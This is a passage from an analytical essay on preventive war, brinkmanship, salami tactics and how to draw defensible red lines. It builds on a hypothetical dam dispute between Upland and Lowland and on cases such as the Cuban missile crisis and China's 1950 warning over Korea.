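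Large jumps in strength are dangerous for a similar reason. Fearon found that two states need never fight over a series of concessions that strengthen one side, as long as that side's strength rises smoothly. But conceding a mountain pass may lead to war, because whoever holds it suddenly has much better odds of winning. Powell shows that when war destroys a lasting share of the prize, such a jump makes war certain only if it is at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points in the example.

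A rival may attack even when the balance is not shifting, because standing guard is expensive. Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the indefinite cost of deterring it "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. If Upland stops at 75 metres but keeps a large army on the border, Lowland may be in much the same position.

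### When the rival cannot see what is happening

Many ways of gaining strength are harder to see than a dam. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, which a state can choose not to make. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. War becomes possible when the investment may go unnoticed.

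Suppose that Upland could secretly build air defences around the dam. Building them would cost Upland 6 units and shift 30 units from Lowland to Upland next year. Bombing the site now would leave Lowland 20 units worse off than a year of peace. That is less than the 30 it would lose to the defences, so Lowland will bomb if it finds evidence of the work. If Lowland has at least an 80 per cent chance of finding it, Upland's expected gain is no more than the 6 units it would spend, and the defences are not worth starting.

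If the chance of detection is only 50 per cent, Upland builds the defences with a probability of 80 per cent, by Debs and Monteiro's formulas. Lowland bombs whenever it finds evidence, and 60 per cent of the time when it finds none. War breaks out with a probability of 76 per cent, and in about one war in six, Upland had built nothing. Even if Upland stops of its own accord, it still faces a 60 per cent chance of attack, because Lowland cannot tell that it has stopped.

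One way round this would be for Lowland to pay Upland to leave the defences unbuilt, but Debs and Monteiro show that this can fail however patient the two countries are. The payments give Lowland a further reason to attack, since a successful attack would remove the danger without any payment.

The rival's information also changes as the work proceeds. In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), one state imperfectly observes another's nuclear programme, as outsiders have with Iran's. If there is no deal, the observer attacks once the programme seems close to success. The reaction threshold therefore depends on how advanced the observer believes the programme is, and the programme may actually be more advanced or far less so. Depending on luck, the result may be a surprise bomb, a crisis over suspected progress or a mistaken war.

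Better intelligence helps in Debs and Monteiro's model, but its effects may be more mixed in practice. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a Chicago Policy Review article on Bas and Coe's work, warns that better intelligence, sabotage and similar measures may discourage some states from seeking a bomb and encourage others.

A state can also approach the threshold to get better terms for stopping. In a related study, Bas and Coe find that deals to end a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or when it seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, even though the punishment for breaking it is immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A state that expects a late offer will therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme. This gives Upland a reason to build closer to the threshold than it wants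 to stay. Doing so is risky because Lowland may mistake the last metres for the start of the advance it wanted to prevent.

### Deterrence or spiral?

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models that lead to opposite predictions about what Lowland will think if Upland stops at 75 metres.

In the *deterrence model*, the rival wants to gain at the other side's expense and looks for signs of weakness. If Upland stops, Lowland concludes that threats work and demands that Upland tear down the top 10 metres. In the *spiral model*, the rival mainly wants to be safe, and pressure creates the threat it was meant to prevent. In this repeated security dilemma, Lowland responds to new metres with bombers, and Upland responds to the bombers by building faster. Each new metre lowers Lowland's reaction threshold, so the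 threshold drops as Upland builds towards it.

If Upland holds back when Lowland is predatory, it may lose far more than the electricity it gives up. But standing firm when Lowland is frightened may start a war that neither side wanted.

Fearon doubts that the spiral model explains war as it stands. If Upland foresaw that its metres would lead Lowland to bomb, it should have looked for a bargain. If it did not foresee this, we still need to explain why Lowland failed to make its fears clear. The likely explanation is again private information, since a predatory Lowland would also say that it was only afraid.

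*Military Spending and War* compares defence spending and armed conflict across countries over 75 years. Increases in spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and reduced it slightly in the long run, though wars were bloodier when spending was higher. This counts against the idea that military build-ups generally set off wars. But the average effect could also be zero if build-ups deterred some rivals and provoked others, so Upland cannot learn from this result which kind of rival it has.

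Upland needs evidence about Lowland in particular:

- *How its arming responds.* A frightened Lowland should buy fewer bombers when Upland slows down. A predatory one should buy as many as before, or more.
- *What would satisfy it.* If Lowland fears for its water, a guaranteed flow with inspectors at the gates should settle most of the dispute. New demands about fishing rights or border villages would point the other way.
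- *What it does with a concession.* A Lowland that wanted safety should relax after getting what it asked for, whereas one that wanted gains should ask for more.

Britain went through a long test of the last kind in the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan of the British Foreign Office thought this might be, but was not necessarily, the first step in an expansion eastwards. Britain and France then made larger concessions in the hope of satisfying Hitler. According to Powell, after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that satisfying him would take more than it was willing to concede. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Better information made war more likely here, because Britain learned that it faced a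 rival it would rather fight than accommodate.

The test also sacrificed military power, because control of Czechoslovakia was a source of it. Upland would sacrifice less by halting the dam for a year if it kept its workers and machines ready. Suppose Upland thinks Lowland is equally likely to be frightened or predatory. There is a 70 per cent chance that a frightened Lowland would respond to the halt by cancelling its bomber order, and a 20 per cent chance that a predatory one would. If Lowland cancels, the chance that it is frightened rises from 50 to 78 per cent. If it does not, the chance falls to 27 per cent.

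But a predatory Lowland may guess that Upland is testing it. If it then cancels the order with a probability of 60 per cent, to make Upland feel safe, a cancellation raises the chance that it is not predatory to only 54 per cent. Upland should therefore give more weight to acts that would seriously set back a predatory Lowland, such as scrapping bombers it already has, than to the cancellation of an order it can place again next year.

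Lowland may fit neither model. In the commitment problem, it understands Upland perfectly and is no greedier than Upland, yet it still prefers to attack. Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up this reasoning as "better now than later". Evidence for this case would be that Lowland timed its preparations to the construction schedule, with bombers due before the gates close, and paid little attention to how friendly Upland sounded. Threats would do little to stop Lowland, because it already expects a war and still prefers one now. Kind words would also do little, because they cannot bind a stronger Upland later. To prevent an attack, Upland would have to change the construction schedule or the size of the dam.

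## When does pressing on pay?

Upland may lose more than electricity by stopping at 75 metres. Lowland may learn that a vague warning is enough to stop a dam, and may then try the same method in the next quarrel, over fishing or the border. Nobody will find out whether Lowland would have tolerated 90 metres.

Bombing the dam would start a war that Lowland does not want, so its government has strong reasons to tolerate one more metre. If Upland always holds back in case Lowland is easily provoked, Lowland gains by seeming easily provoked. Supporters of Western aid to Ukraine have made this argument for sending weapons that Russian warnings seemed to rule out.

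### The threat that leaves something to chance

Upland could also use the danger of war to apply pressure. This seems unworkable if a war would ruin both countries, because neither could believably threaten to start one. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes this as the basic puzzle of nuclear deterrence, which is why two states' forces don't cancel out when each state can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

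The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) offered a way around the puzzle in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A state can make war somewhat more likely, instead of threatening to start one, and leave both sides to live with the risk until one gives in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". For example, Upland might send fighter patrols over the dam, within range of Lowland's aircraft. Upland does not intend a war, but a nervous pilot might start one on any day the patrols fly.

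This is *brinkmanship*, deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first. Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where two climbers roped together may slide off at any point. At the edge of a cliff, they could see exactly how far it is safe to go, but on this slope they can't.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain that a strategist must use the smallest threat that will work, because threats can fail or be carried out by accident. If a threat were certain to work, its size wouldn't matter, since nobody would have to carry it out. A threat can be made smaller by lowering the chance of harm, so threatening a 4 per cent chance of war is a much smaller threat than threatening war itself.

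### Who gives way first?

Powell defines a state's *resolve* as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. The same idea works for the dam. Let *w* be the value of prevailing, *s* the value of giving way and *d* the value of a war. Running a risk *r* is exactly as good as giving way when (1 − *r*)*w* + *rd* = *s*, so resolve is

*R* = (*w* − *s*) / (*w* − *d*).

Suppose these values are 10, −10 and −190 for Upland, and 20, −20 and −180 for Lowland. Upland's resolve is then 20/200, or 10 per cent, and Lowland's is 20 per cent.

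If both countries know this, there is no crisis. Upland knows that Lowland would stay in the contest longer, so it gives way at the outset and avoids the risk. The two countries don't need to know the exact figures, only which of them is more resolute. In Powell's account, a brinkmanship crisis arises only when the balance of resolve is uncertain, because then each side may expect the other to back down.

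Suppose Upland thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Lowland is irresolute. If it is, it will give way to the patrols four times out of five, and if it is resolute it never will. The overall chance that Lowland gives way is therefore 48 per cent. The patrols carry a 4 per cent risk of war, and if Lowland holds out, Upland will call them off and give way itself. Upland's expected payoff is then

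0.04 × (−190) + 0.96 × (0.48 × 10 + 0.52 × (−10)), or about −8.

Giving way at once would yield −10, so Upland sends the patrols. It should send them whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 37.5 per cent.

Suppose Lowland holds out. The chance that it is irresolute falls from 60 to 23 per cent, and the chance that it will give way to a second, equally dangerous step is only about 18 per cent, so Upland should back down. But Lowland may in fact be irresolute and have held out for one more day in the hope that Upland would quit. Upland's estimate would then be worse than before. Powell (2009), in *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*, finds this pattern in a model that sets no limit on the number of steps. As a crisis goes on, the two states generally become less likely to escalate, and each grows more confident that the other is resolute. If both are irresolute, they misjudge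 each other more and more.

A more optimistic Upland might take several steps. Five steps with a 4 per cent risk each carry a combined risk of about 18 per cent, which is more than Upland would have accepted at the start. Yet each step may have looked worthwhile when Upland took it, because the risks it had already survived no longer counted.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) shows that the more resolute state may lose a crisis, and that greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail. The outcome depends on what each side believes about the other as well as on how much risk each would bear. In the same model, reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable.

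These models leave out military strength, which may be a large omission. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds a trade-off that some leaders have faced in real crises, between using more power and limiting risk. If Upland sends fifty fighters instead of five, it is more likely to win a skirmish over the dam, but the skirmish is also more likely to become a war.

### Skill or luck in October 1962?

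The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of brinkmanship that succeeded. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, so the outcome was partly a bargain.

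Powell quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that leading officials in the crisis believed nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side. Trachtenberg also concluded that they accepted some risk of war and deliberately manipulated it to limit what the Soviet Union could do. Powell adds that leaders in such a contest need not be bold, because they may hate raising the risk but hate backing down more.

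But success is poor evidence that the risk was small. Dixit and colleagues fitted a game-theoretic model to the crisis, and their results suggest that it came very close to disaster.

Events at sea on 27 October also created a risk that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen or could have stopped in time. American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew had been out of contact with Moscow and did not know whether war had begun. Vadim Orlov, a signals officer on board, later recalled that the captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him. Other accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

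Trachtenberg himself had doubts about the broader theory that leaders "lose control" and stumble into great wars. Much strategic thinking, including Schelling's, rests on that theory, according to a 2023 roundtable in RJISSF, an online forum on security studies. If Trachtenberg's doubts are right, brinkmanship is safer than it looks, and it can still work as long as leaders believe in the danger. But Pauly, who identifies accidents, self-control and the control of others as three mechanisms of brinkmanship, argues that catastrophe remains possible even when people still have a choice, as the frightened captain of B-59 may have had.

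### Advancing in slices

Upland can try to avoid a contest of nerves by making each step too small to fight over, an approach known as *salami tactics*. Schelling's example is a child whose parents have told him not to go into the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades about, and soon he is swimming.

Suppose Lowland loses 3 units for each extra metre and would lose 20 in a war. Lowland would not go to war over one metre, but after ten metres it has lost 30 units, more than it would have lost in a war.

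A *fait accompli* is a gain that one side takes by itself before the other can prevent it. The loser must then accept the loss or start a fight to reverse it. Khrushchev attempted one in Cuba, where he wanted the missiles in place before Washington learned of them.

*By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), by the political scientist Dan Altman, examines how states have taken territory from one another since 1918. Altman found 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, a count reported in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). In the same period, only 13 publicly declared threats led a state to cede territory. His later book, *Taking Territory*, draws on 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, but today they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid war.

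This is probably the best evidence for pressing on below a rival's threshold. A state that stopped at every objection would give up the way states have most often gained territory. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on nuclear crises, argues that nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion, which is another reason to prefer small seizures to open brinkmanship.

However, the counts do not show that a typical small step is safe. States presumably seize land where they expect little resistance. A tally of successful seizures also leaves out attempts that failed and seizures that no state dared to attempt. And since Altman counted only public threats, he may have missed private ones that worked.

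Many small steps can also cross the threshold without anyone choosing to. Lowland may ignore nine metres and bomb the dam over the tenth, which matters no more than the others, because its cabinet has started adding up the increases. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger's seizures and the adversary's efforts to counter them, so Upland should expect Lowland to adapt.

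The government may not even have ordered the steps. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of the land largely fails to explain attempts at conquest since 1945. They suggest that many of these attempts originate in the career incentives of military officers, who seize territory to be seen doing so. If an ambitious Upland officer occupies a hill across the river, Lowland may think Upland's cabinet ordered it and respond to a plan the cabinet never made.

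War on the Rocks contrasts gradual probing with faits accomplis that settle the matter at once, such as Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956. Probing gives an actor a chance to gauge the rival's mood and stop. A single decisive act gives the rival less time to prevent it, but the actor learns how the rival will react only when it is too late to stop short.

### Does giving way invite the next demand?

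Schelling thought that a country's reputation for standing firm was one of the few things worth fighting over. If he was right, Upland should consider the harm to its reputation from stopping, as well as the lost electricity.

Daryl Press disputed this in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in several crises and found that they looked mainly at the opponent's current power and interests. Between 1958 and 1961, Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers over Berlin and let them pass. American and British officials still took his threats seriously because Soviet military power was growing. In August 1939, Hitler dismissed the British and French leaders as the little worms he had seen at Munich, but in Press's reading even he judged their threats largely by their military weakness.

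Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reached a different result in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). In their statistical study of disputes between states, countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They argue that research on crises tends to miss this effect because a reputation for firmness has much of its effect earlier, by keeping rivals from starting a crisis. Both findings can be true, since Lowland may consider Upland's past behaviour when deciding whether to start a quarrel and Upland's air force once the quarrel has begun.

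The harm from a bad reputation is still limited. Suppose that giving way adds a one-in-ten chance of a later dispute in which Upland would lose 30 units, which is an expected loss of 3 units. In the patrol example, a 4 per cent risk of war carries an expected loss of more than 7 units, because war is 180 units worse for Upland than giving way. Upland can also reduce the harm to its reputation by stopping before Lowland has threatened anything, because Lowland then has less reason to conclude that threats work.

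### When the rival's first reaction is mild

Upland can locate Lowland's threshold exactly only by crossing it. Whether the knowledge is worth having depends on what a crossing costs.

In the earlier example, with the threshold somewhere between 40 and 100 metres, Upland did best to stop at 40 because crossing the threshold would cost it the dam and another 100 units. Suppose instead that Lowland closes its port when Upland builds the first metre past the threshold, which costs Upland 10 units, and reopens it when Upland takes that metre down. Upland should then keep building, one metre at a time, until it reaches the threshold or 90 metres. This plan is worth about 61 units on average, compared with 40 for stopping at 40 metres.

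Pressing on works only if Upland can undo a step and Lowland reacts quickly. If Upland builds ten metres a year and Lowland takes three years to respond, the dam may be 30 metres too high by the time Lowland closes the port. Lowland may also have ordered more bombers by then, and removing one metre will not satisfy it.

Pressing on is also worthwhile only if Lowland's first reaction is reliably mild or the worst first reaction is bearable. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Lowland skips the port closure and goes straight to bombing. If the bombing would destroy the dam and do 100 units of further damage, Upland should still build to about 81 metres, but if the further damage would be 1,000 units, it should stop at 40.

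## Where can a line be drawn that will hold?

If Upland decides to stop at 40 metres, it still has to stay there. Its next government will want 41, and Lowland may see 40 as a pause on the way to 50. Upland needs a *defensible line*, a stopping point it can hold.

A line can be defensible in two senses. It may be strong enough to withstand pressure, like a mountain pass or the narrow neck of Korea, where an army has only a short front to guard. Or there may be a clear reason to stop there and no further.

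West Berlin was defensible only in the second sense. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and the Soviet army could have overrun its small American, British and French garrison within days. But the Soviets could not take any part of it without fighting the soldiers of all three powers. Such a force is called a tripwire. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, thinks tripwires are often the best way to prevent small land grabs, though he warns that placing one can provoke the rival. He sees the absence of Japanese troops on the Senkaku Islands, which Japan holds and China claims, as a serious weakness.

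In the reverse case, the position is strong but there is no reason to stop there. Upland's army might be able to hold a ridge across the border indefinitely, but if the next ridge is just as good, Lowland will expect the army to keep advancing.

### Why "none" is easier to keep than "not too many"

A *focal point* is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails without consulting their partner, and they would win money only if both named the same side. One partner would get $3 and the other $2 if both named heads, with the amounts swapped for tails. Of the 22 people who would get more from tails, 15 still named heads, which seemed the more obvious choice.

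Enemies in a limited war have a similar problem. Both may want limits, but they can hardly discuss them, and each prefers limits that favour its own side. Schelling's example is poison gas, which the European armies of the Second World War did not use against each other on the battlefield. He lists other rules they could have adopted, such as allowing gas only for defending forces or only against soldiers (quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*). Some of these might have been fairer, but unlike "no gas", they would have required each side to guess which rule the other had in mind.

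The same applies to the use of nuclear weapons. If ten are acceptable, Schelling asks, why not eleven, or a hundred? If they are acceptable against troops, how close to a village may they fall? Everyone recognises the first explosion as a breach of a total ban, but under a limit of ten, the eleventh looks much like the tenth, and a government would find it hard to justify a drastic response to it.

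A river can do the same for territory. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* describes soldiers fighting over a city. If one side retreats 13 kilometres, the other may expect a further retreat, unless the retreating side has reached the only river in the city. The river also helps an advancing army that wants to stop, because crossing it would suggest that the army's aims have no limit. Schelling calls the Yalu River "doubly distinctive" because it is also the border between North Korea and Manchuria. *Threading the Needle* (2025) similarly recommends that, for conflicts with nuclear rivals, American planners prepare conventional operations that respect geographic boundaries or spare certain weapons platforms that serve both nuclear and conventional purposes.

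But the most obvious line may require giving up a lot. "No dam" is a better focal point than "no dam above 40 metres", but Upland would lose 40 units of safe electricity.

### Four ways round a red line

A rival that wants to advance will look for weaknesses in the line. Altman identifies four in his 2015 thesis and in a 2018 article, *Advancing without Attacking*:

- *The line is arbitrary.* Nothing distinguishes it from a point slightly further on, so the rival takes a small step past it. The nuclear deal of 2015 capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent. In 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal, Iran went to about 4.5 per cent, which was hardly worth a war. By 2021 it had reached 60 per cent.
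- *The line is imprecise.* The rival chooses the reading that suits it. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count as introduced.
- *The line is unverifiable.* The rival crosses it and denies having done so. The soldiers who took over Crimea in 2014 wore no insignia, and Moscow at first denied that they were Russian.
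- *The line is incomplete.* The rival goes round it. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. The Western powers supplied the city by air, and the Soviets could have stopped them only by shooting down transport planes.

Two-thirds of the land grabs in Altman's data since 1918 targeted a geographical grey area, either an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. Such seizures rarely lead to war. Of the 36 island seizures he counts in that period, only the one in the Falklands did. This is good evidence that grey areas attract seizures, though states may also leave areas grey because they don't care much about them.

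According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), a defender should accept a fait accompli when the harm from retaliating would outweigh the present and future influence the defender could expect to save. The tactic becomes less effective with use, because frequent and brazen steps make the defender suspect that the rival will never be satisfied.

Altman's theory assumes that both sides are reluctant to use force first. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* argues that this is not true of India and Pakistan, which are both willing to use force when an opportunity arises. Finding a gap in the line is then less useful, because the other side may use force anyway.

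### How wide should the safety margin be?

Fisheries scientists have a formula for this. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fishing in the North Atlantic, and ICES's *Technical Guidelines* (2017) set out the reference points it uses. F is the rate at which fishing kills the fish in a stock, and F_lim is the rate that scientists consider dangerous. The precautionary limit is

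F_pa = F_lim × exp(−1.645σ).

Here σ measures the uncertainty in the estimate of F, as the standard error of its logarithm. *Fpa from Flim*, the documentation for software that applies the formula, explains that staying below F_pa makes scientists at least 95 per cent sure that F is below F_lim. The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which only 5 per cent of errors are more than 1.645 standard deviations too low.

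The limit is about 85 per cent of the estimated danger point if σ is 0.1, 61 per cent if σ is 0.3 and 44 per cent if σ is 0.5. These figures use the 2017 version of ICES's framework, which has changed over the past 25 years, as *An empirical review of ICES reference points* (2022) describes.

This formula deals with uncertainty about how much fishing is taking place, as if Upland did not know the exact height of its own dam. But the same calculation works for an uncertain threshold if the errors are distributed in the same way. With a best estimate of 70 metres for the threshold and a σ of 0.3, Upland would stop at about 43 metres.

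A fixed 5 per cent risk is not right for every actor, because the formula ignores how much damage a failure would do. In the earlier example, where the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 100 metres, there is a 5 per cent chance that it lies below 43. Under the stopping rule, 43 metres is the right place to stop only if the flood would do 14 units of damage. If the damage is 100, building to 43 metres yields about 36 units on average, while stopping at 40 is certain to yield 40.

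The planetary-boundaries framework, which proposes limits to human pressure on the climate and other Earth systems, uses a simpler rule. It sets the limit for each pressure at the lower end of an estimated range of uncertainty. For carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the range is 350 to 450 parts per million, so the limit is 350. Steffen, Richardson and colleagues (2015) note in *Planetary boundaries* that the stable conditions of the past 11,700 years are the only ones known for certain to support modern societies. Upland has a similar reason for stopping at 40 metres, the greatest height the rock is certain to bear.

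Planetary boundaries do not depend on a sudden threshold. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017) explains that most of the processes are assumed to have no such threshold, and that even where evidence supports one, the boundary is not set at its estimated position. But a good scientific reason for a limit does not make people keep to it. Carbon dioxide passed the boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, with nothing to distinguish that year from the one before.

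### Why there is no σ for a rival

Scientists can estimate σ for a fish stock because they collect data on it year after year. Upland has no such data on Lowland, which may never have bombed a dam. Even if it had, a new cabinet might decide differently.

A rival may not have a fixed threshold to estimate. *What are Putin's red lines?* argues that Russia has no red lines, only a range of options at each moment and perceptions of their risks and benefits, and that the West should try to influence those perceptions. It notes that the Soviet position in the Cuban missile crisis shifted within days.

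That argument can encourage too much confidence. Russia's opponents had crossed many of its supposed red lines by 2024, and some commentators concluded that the West could do almost anything without risking escalation. Defense Priorities disputed this as President Biden considered letting Ukraine use Western missiles against targets deep inside Russia. A rival's past restraint shows only that it found the earlier steps tolerable at the time, and even a rival with no fixed line may react to the next one.

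Unlike fish, Lowland also has a reason to mislead the people estimating its threshold. If it knew that Upland always stopped at 61 per cent of the estimated threshold, it could get a dam about 6 metres lower for every 10 metres it took off Upland's estimate, and a few angry speeches might be enough to lower that estimate.

Upland should therefore not put a made-up σ into the formula. It can still ask its analysts for the lowest threshold they consider plausible, work out how much it would lose in a war, and use the stopping rule to find roughly where to stop. It can then look near that height for a line with a reason behind it.

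### Should a red line be clear or vague?

Lowland has to decide how clearly to state its threshold. If Upland knows where the threshold is, it can build right up to it. Being vague may make Upland stop well short, but it may also lead Upland to misjudge the threshold and start a war.

Suppose Lowland will bomb any dam higher than 80 metres, because such a dam could cut off the river altogether. Each metre up to that height costs Lowland 1 unit, and a war would cost it 300. If it announces the line and Upland believes it, Upland builds to 80 metres and Lowland loses 80. If it says nothing, a cautious Upland stops at 40, but there is some probability *q* that Upland goes too far. Silence is better for Lowland if

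40(1 − *q*) + 300*q* < 80,

which means that *q* must be below about 15 per cent. Vagueness therefore suits a state that faces a cautious rival and could survive a mistake. It is a poor choice when the rival is overconfident or when a war would be ruinous.

Misjudgement may be most likely at the start of a crisis. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) report some indication that crises are most prone to escalation in their early stages, because the two sides often do not yet understand each other's red lines.

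Even a clear red line can fail, because an adversary can simply ignore it, as Altman and Powers (2022) point out in *When Redlines Fail*. A government that then moves the line loses credibility. *Why "Red Lines" Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran*, in The American Interest, identifies this danger in the shifting lines on Iran's nuclear programme. An article in War on the Rocks similarly criticised the Trump administration's line on North Korea's missiles. By 2015, American defence officials had said publicly at least four times that North Korea could already hit the United States with a nuclear weapon.

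A state can also be clear about what it forbids and vague about how it will respond. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member decides what action is necessary. Lowland could likewise announce the 80-metre limit without saying whether it would respond to a breach by sending bombers or by closing its port. Upland would then be unlikely to misread the limit, and Lowland would not have committed itself to war over one metre. But Upland may expect the milder response and build the extra metre.

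### Will an early line last?

The slippery-slope argument for stopping early is that later stopping points will be no easier to defend. Schelling considers a single nuclear strike on a bridge over the Yalu, which might seem a unique and important target. He argues that once a government had accepted nuclear weapons in principle, it would find it easier to choose a second target and then a third, each almost as compelling as the last. By this reasoning, the government should stop before the first strike.

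One objection is that this argument also works against the early line. If 60 metres is no better a stopping point than 61, then 40 is no better than 41, and Upland will abandon its limit as soon as electricity is scarce. Worse, it will have given up some electricity in the meantime and taught Lowland not to trust its limits.

This is a good objection to a line that is only a number. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a later government will abandon the 40-metre limit and build to 70. With flood damage of 100, a 70-metre dam is worth −15, so the limit is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 15 = 23.5 units instead of 40.

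Now suppose an old road bridge crosses the gorge at 38 metres, and building any higher means moving the road, at a cost of 10 units. If this reduces the chance of abandonment to 5 per cent, stopping at the bridge is worth about 35 units, which leaves Upland much better off despite giving up 2 metres of safe height.

The bridge also makes it harder for Upland to advance in small slices. Upland gains 1 unit from each metre, so moving the road would benefit it only if it built more than ten further metres. In the earlier example of salami tactics, Lowland would ignore one extra metre but would have good reason to fight over ten.

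An arbitrary line can also gain significance over time. Schelling says some boundaries are "merely lines on a map", yet people can still use them because everyone knows where they are. If both sides have respected such a line for years, crossing it matters in itself. A new limit lacks that history, so it is weakest in its first years.

Iran's nuclear programme shows how hard it can be to choose between an early line and a late one. President Obama's red line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, while the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew his at the capability to make one. Jacques Hymans and Matthew Gratias argue that Netanyahu's view treats having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as essentially the same as having one. Netanyahu's line leaves more time to react, but "capability" can mean many things. Obama's is simpler, though outsiders may not see the weapon being assembled.

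One way to settle such a dispute is to choose whatever is easiest to count. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticises the preference for tangible indicators because he thinks it draws attention away from the rival's goals. A limit on the computing power used to train AI could have the same fault.

### Testing a line

Upland can ask four questions about any proposed stopping point. Can both sides see where the line is? Can both check whether anyone has crossed it? Is it hard to redefine? Is it easier to hold than the next line?

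| Proposed line | Visible? | Checkable? | Hard to redefine? | Cheaper to hold than the next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dam | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it gives up 40 metres that are safe |
| 38 metres, at the bridge | Yes | Yes, from the air | Yes | Yes: going higher means moving the road |
| 40 metres | Once announced | With a survey | Partly: measured from where? | No: 41 metres is as easy to hold |
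| No threat to Lowland's water | No | No | No | No |

The third question matters even when nobody breaks the rules. RAND (2016) describes how states can stretch the stated or tacit thresholds for aggressive behaviour. If the limit is "no threat to Lowland's water", Upland can declare each new metre harmless.

The fourth question is whether a stopping point can withstand pressure from both inside and outside. It is easy to hold if the side that set it would gain little by going further, and if a rival's attempt to push past it would be obvious and difficult. If the next line would be just as easy to hold, people on both sides will expect the first one to fail.

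When no existing line passes the test, an actor can sometimes make one. If the gorge had no bridge, Upland could stop the wall at 40 metres and lay its new railway across the top. Any later government would then have to tear up the track before raising the wall.

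## What happened when states pressed towards a rival's threshold?

In the autumn of 1950, the United Nations army in Korea could have stopped at any of three places, but it stopped at none of them. The first was the 38th parallel, where the war had begun. North Korea had invaded the South in June, and by the end of September the UN forces, mostly Americans and South Koreans under General Douglas MacArthur, had pushed it back to that line. The second was a little over 100 kilometres further north, between the cities of Pyongyang and Wonsan, where the peninsula narrows to about 160 kilometres before widening again. The third was the last good defensive ground before the Yalu River, which forms much of the border with China.

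### A warning through the Indian ambassador

Washington authorised MacArthur to cross the 38th parallel on 27 September, and the UN General Assembly tacitly confirmed this on 7 October, according to Korean War Online, a site that reproduces the US Army's official history. Warnings about China's reaction came in between those dates. The State Department's *Telegram* of 29 September passed on a Dutch report that Beijing was considering armed intervention if American forces crossed. According to China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950), the Chinese foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, said publicly on 1 October, with South Korean troops already over the parallel, that China would not stand idle if imperialists invaded its neighbour.

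Zhou gave the clearest warning on 3 October, when he called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. Two days later, Webb's *Circular telegram* (1950) relayed to American embassies the warning that China would send troops if US forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. According to the summary accompanying the History and Public Policy Program's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou also said that China wanted a peaceful settlement through the UN, with foreign forces leaving Korea first.

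This red line specified both a place and an act, and the exemption for South Koreans even offered a way round it. But Washington had no diplomatic relations with Beijing, and American officials thought Panikkar too friendly to the Communists. President Truman later wrote that the message looked like an attempt to blackmail the General Assembly, which was about to vote on Korea. China would have sent the same warning if it had been bluffing, the same difficulty Fearon found in the Russian warnings of July 1914.

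Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, finds that even officials who doubted that China would intervene grew more worried as threats and intelligence came in. They still concluded that it would not intervene on a full scale, and only a small minority in the State Department expressed considerable concern.

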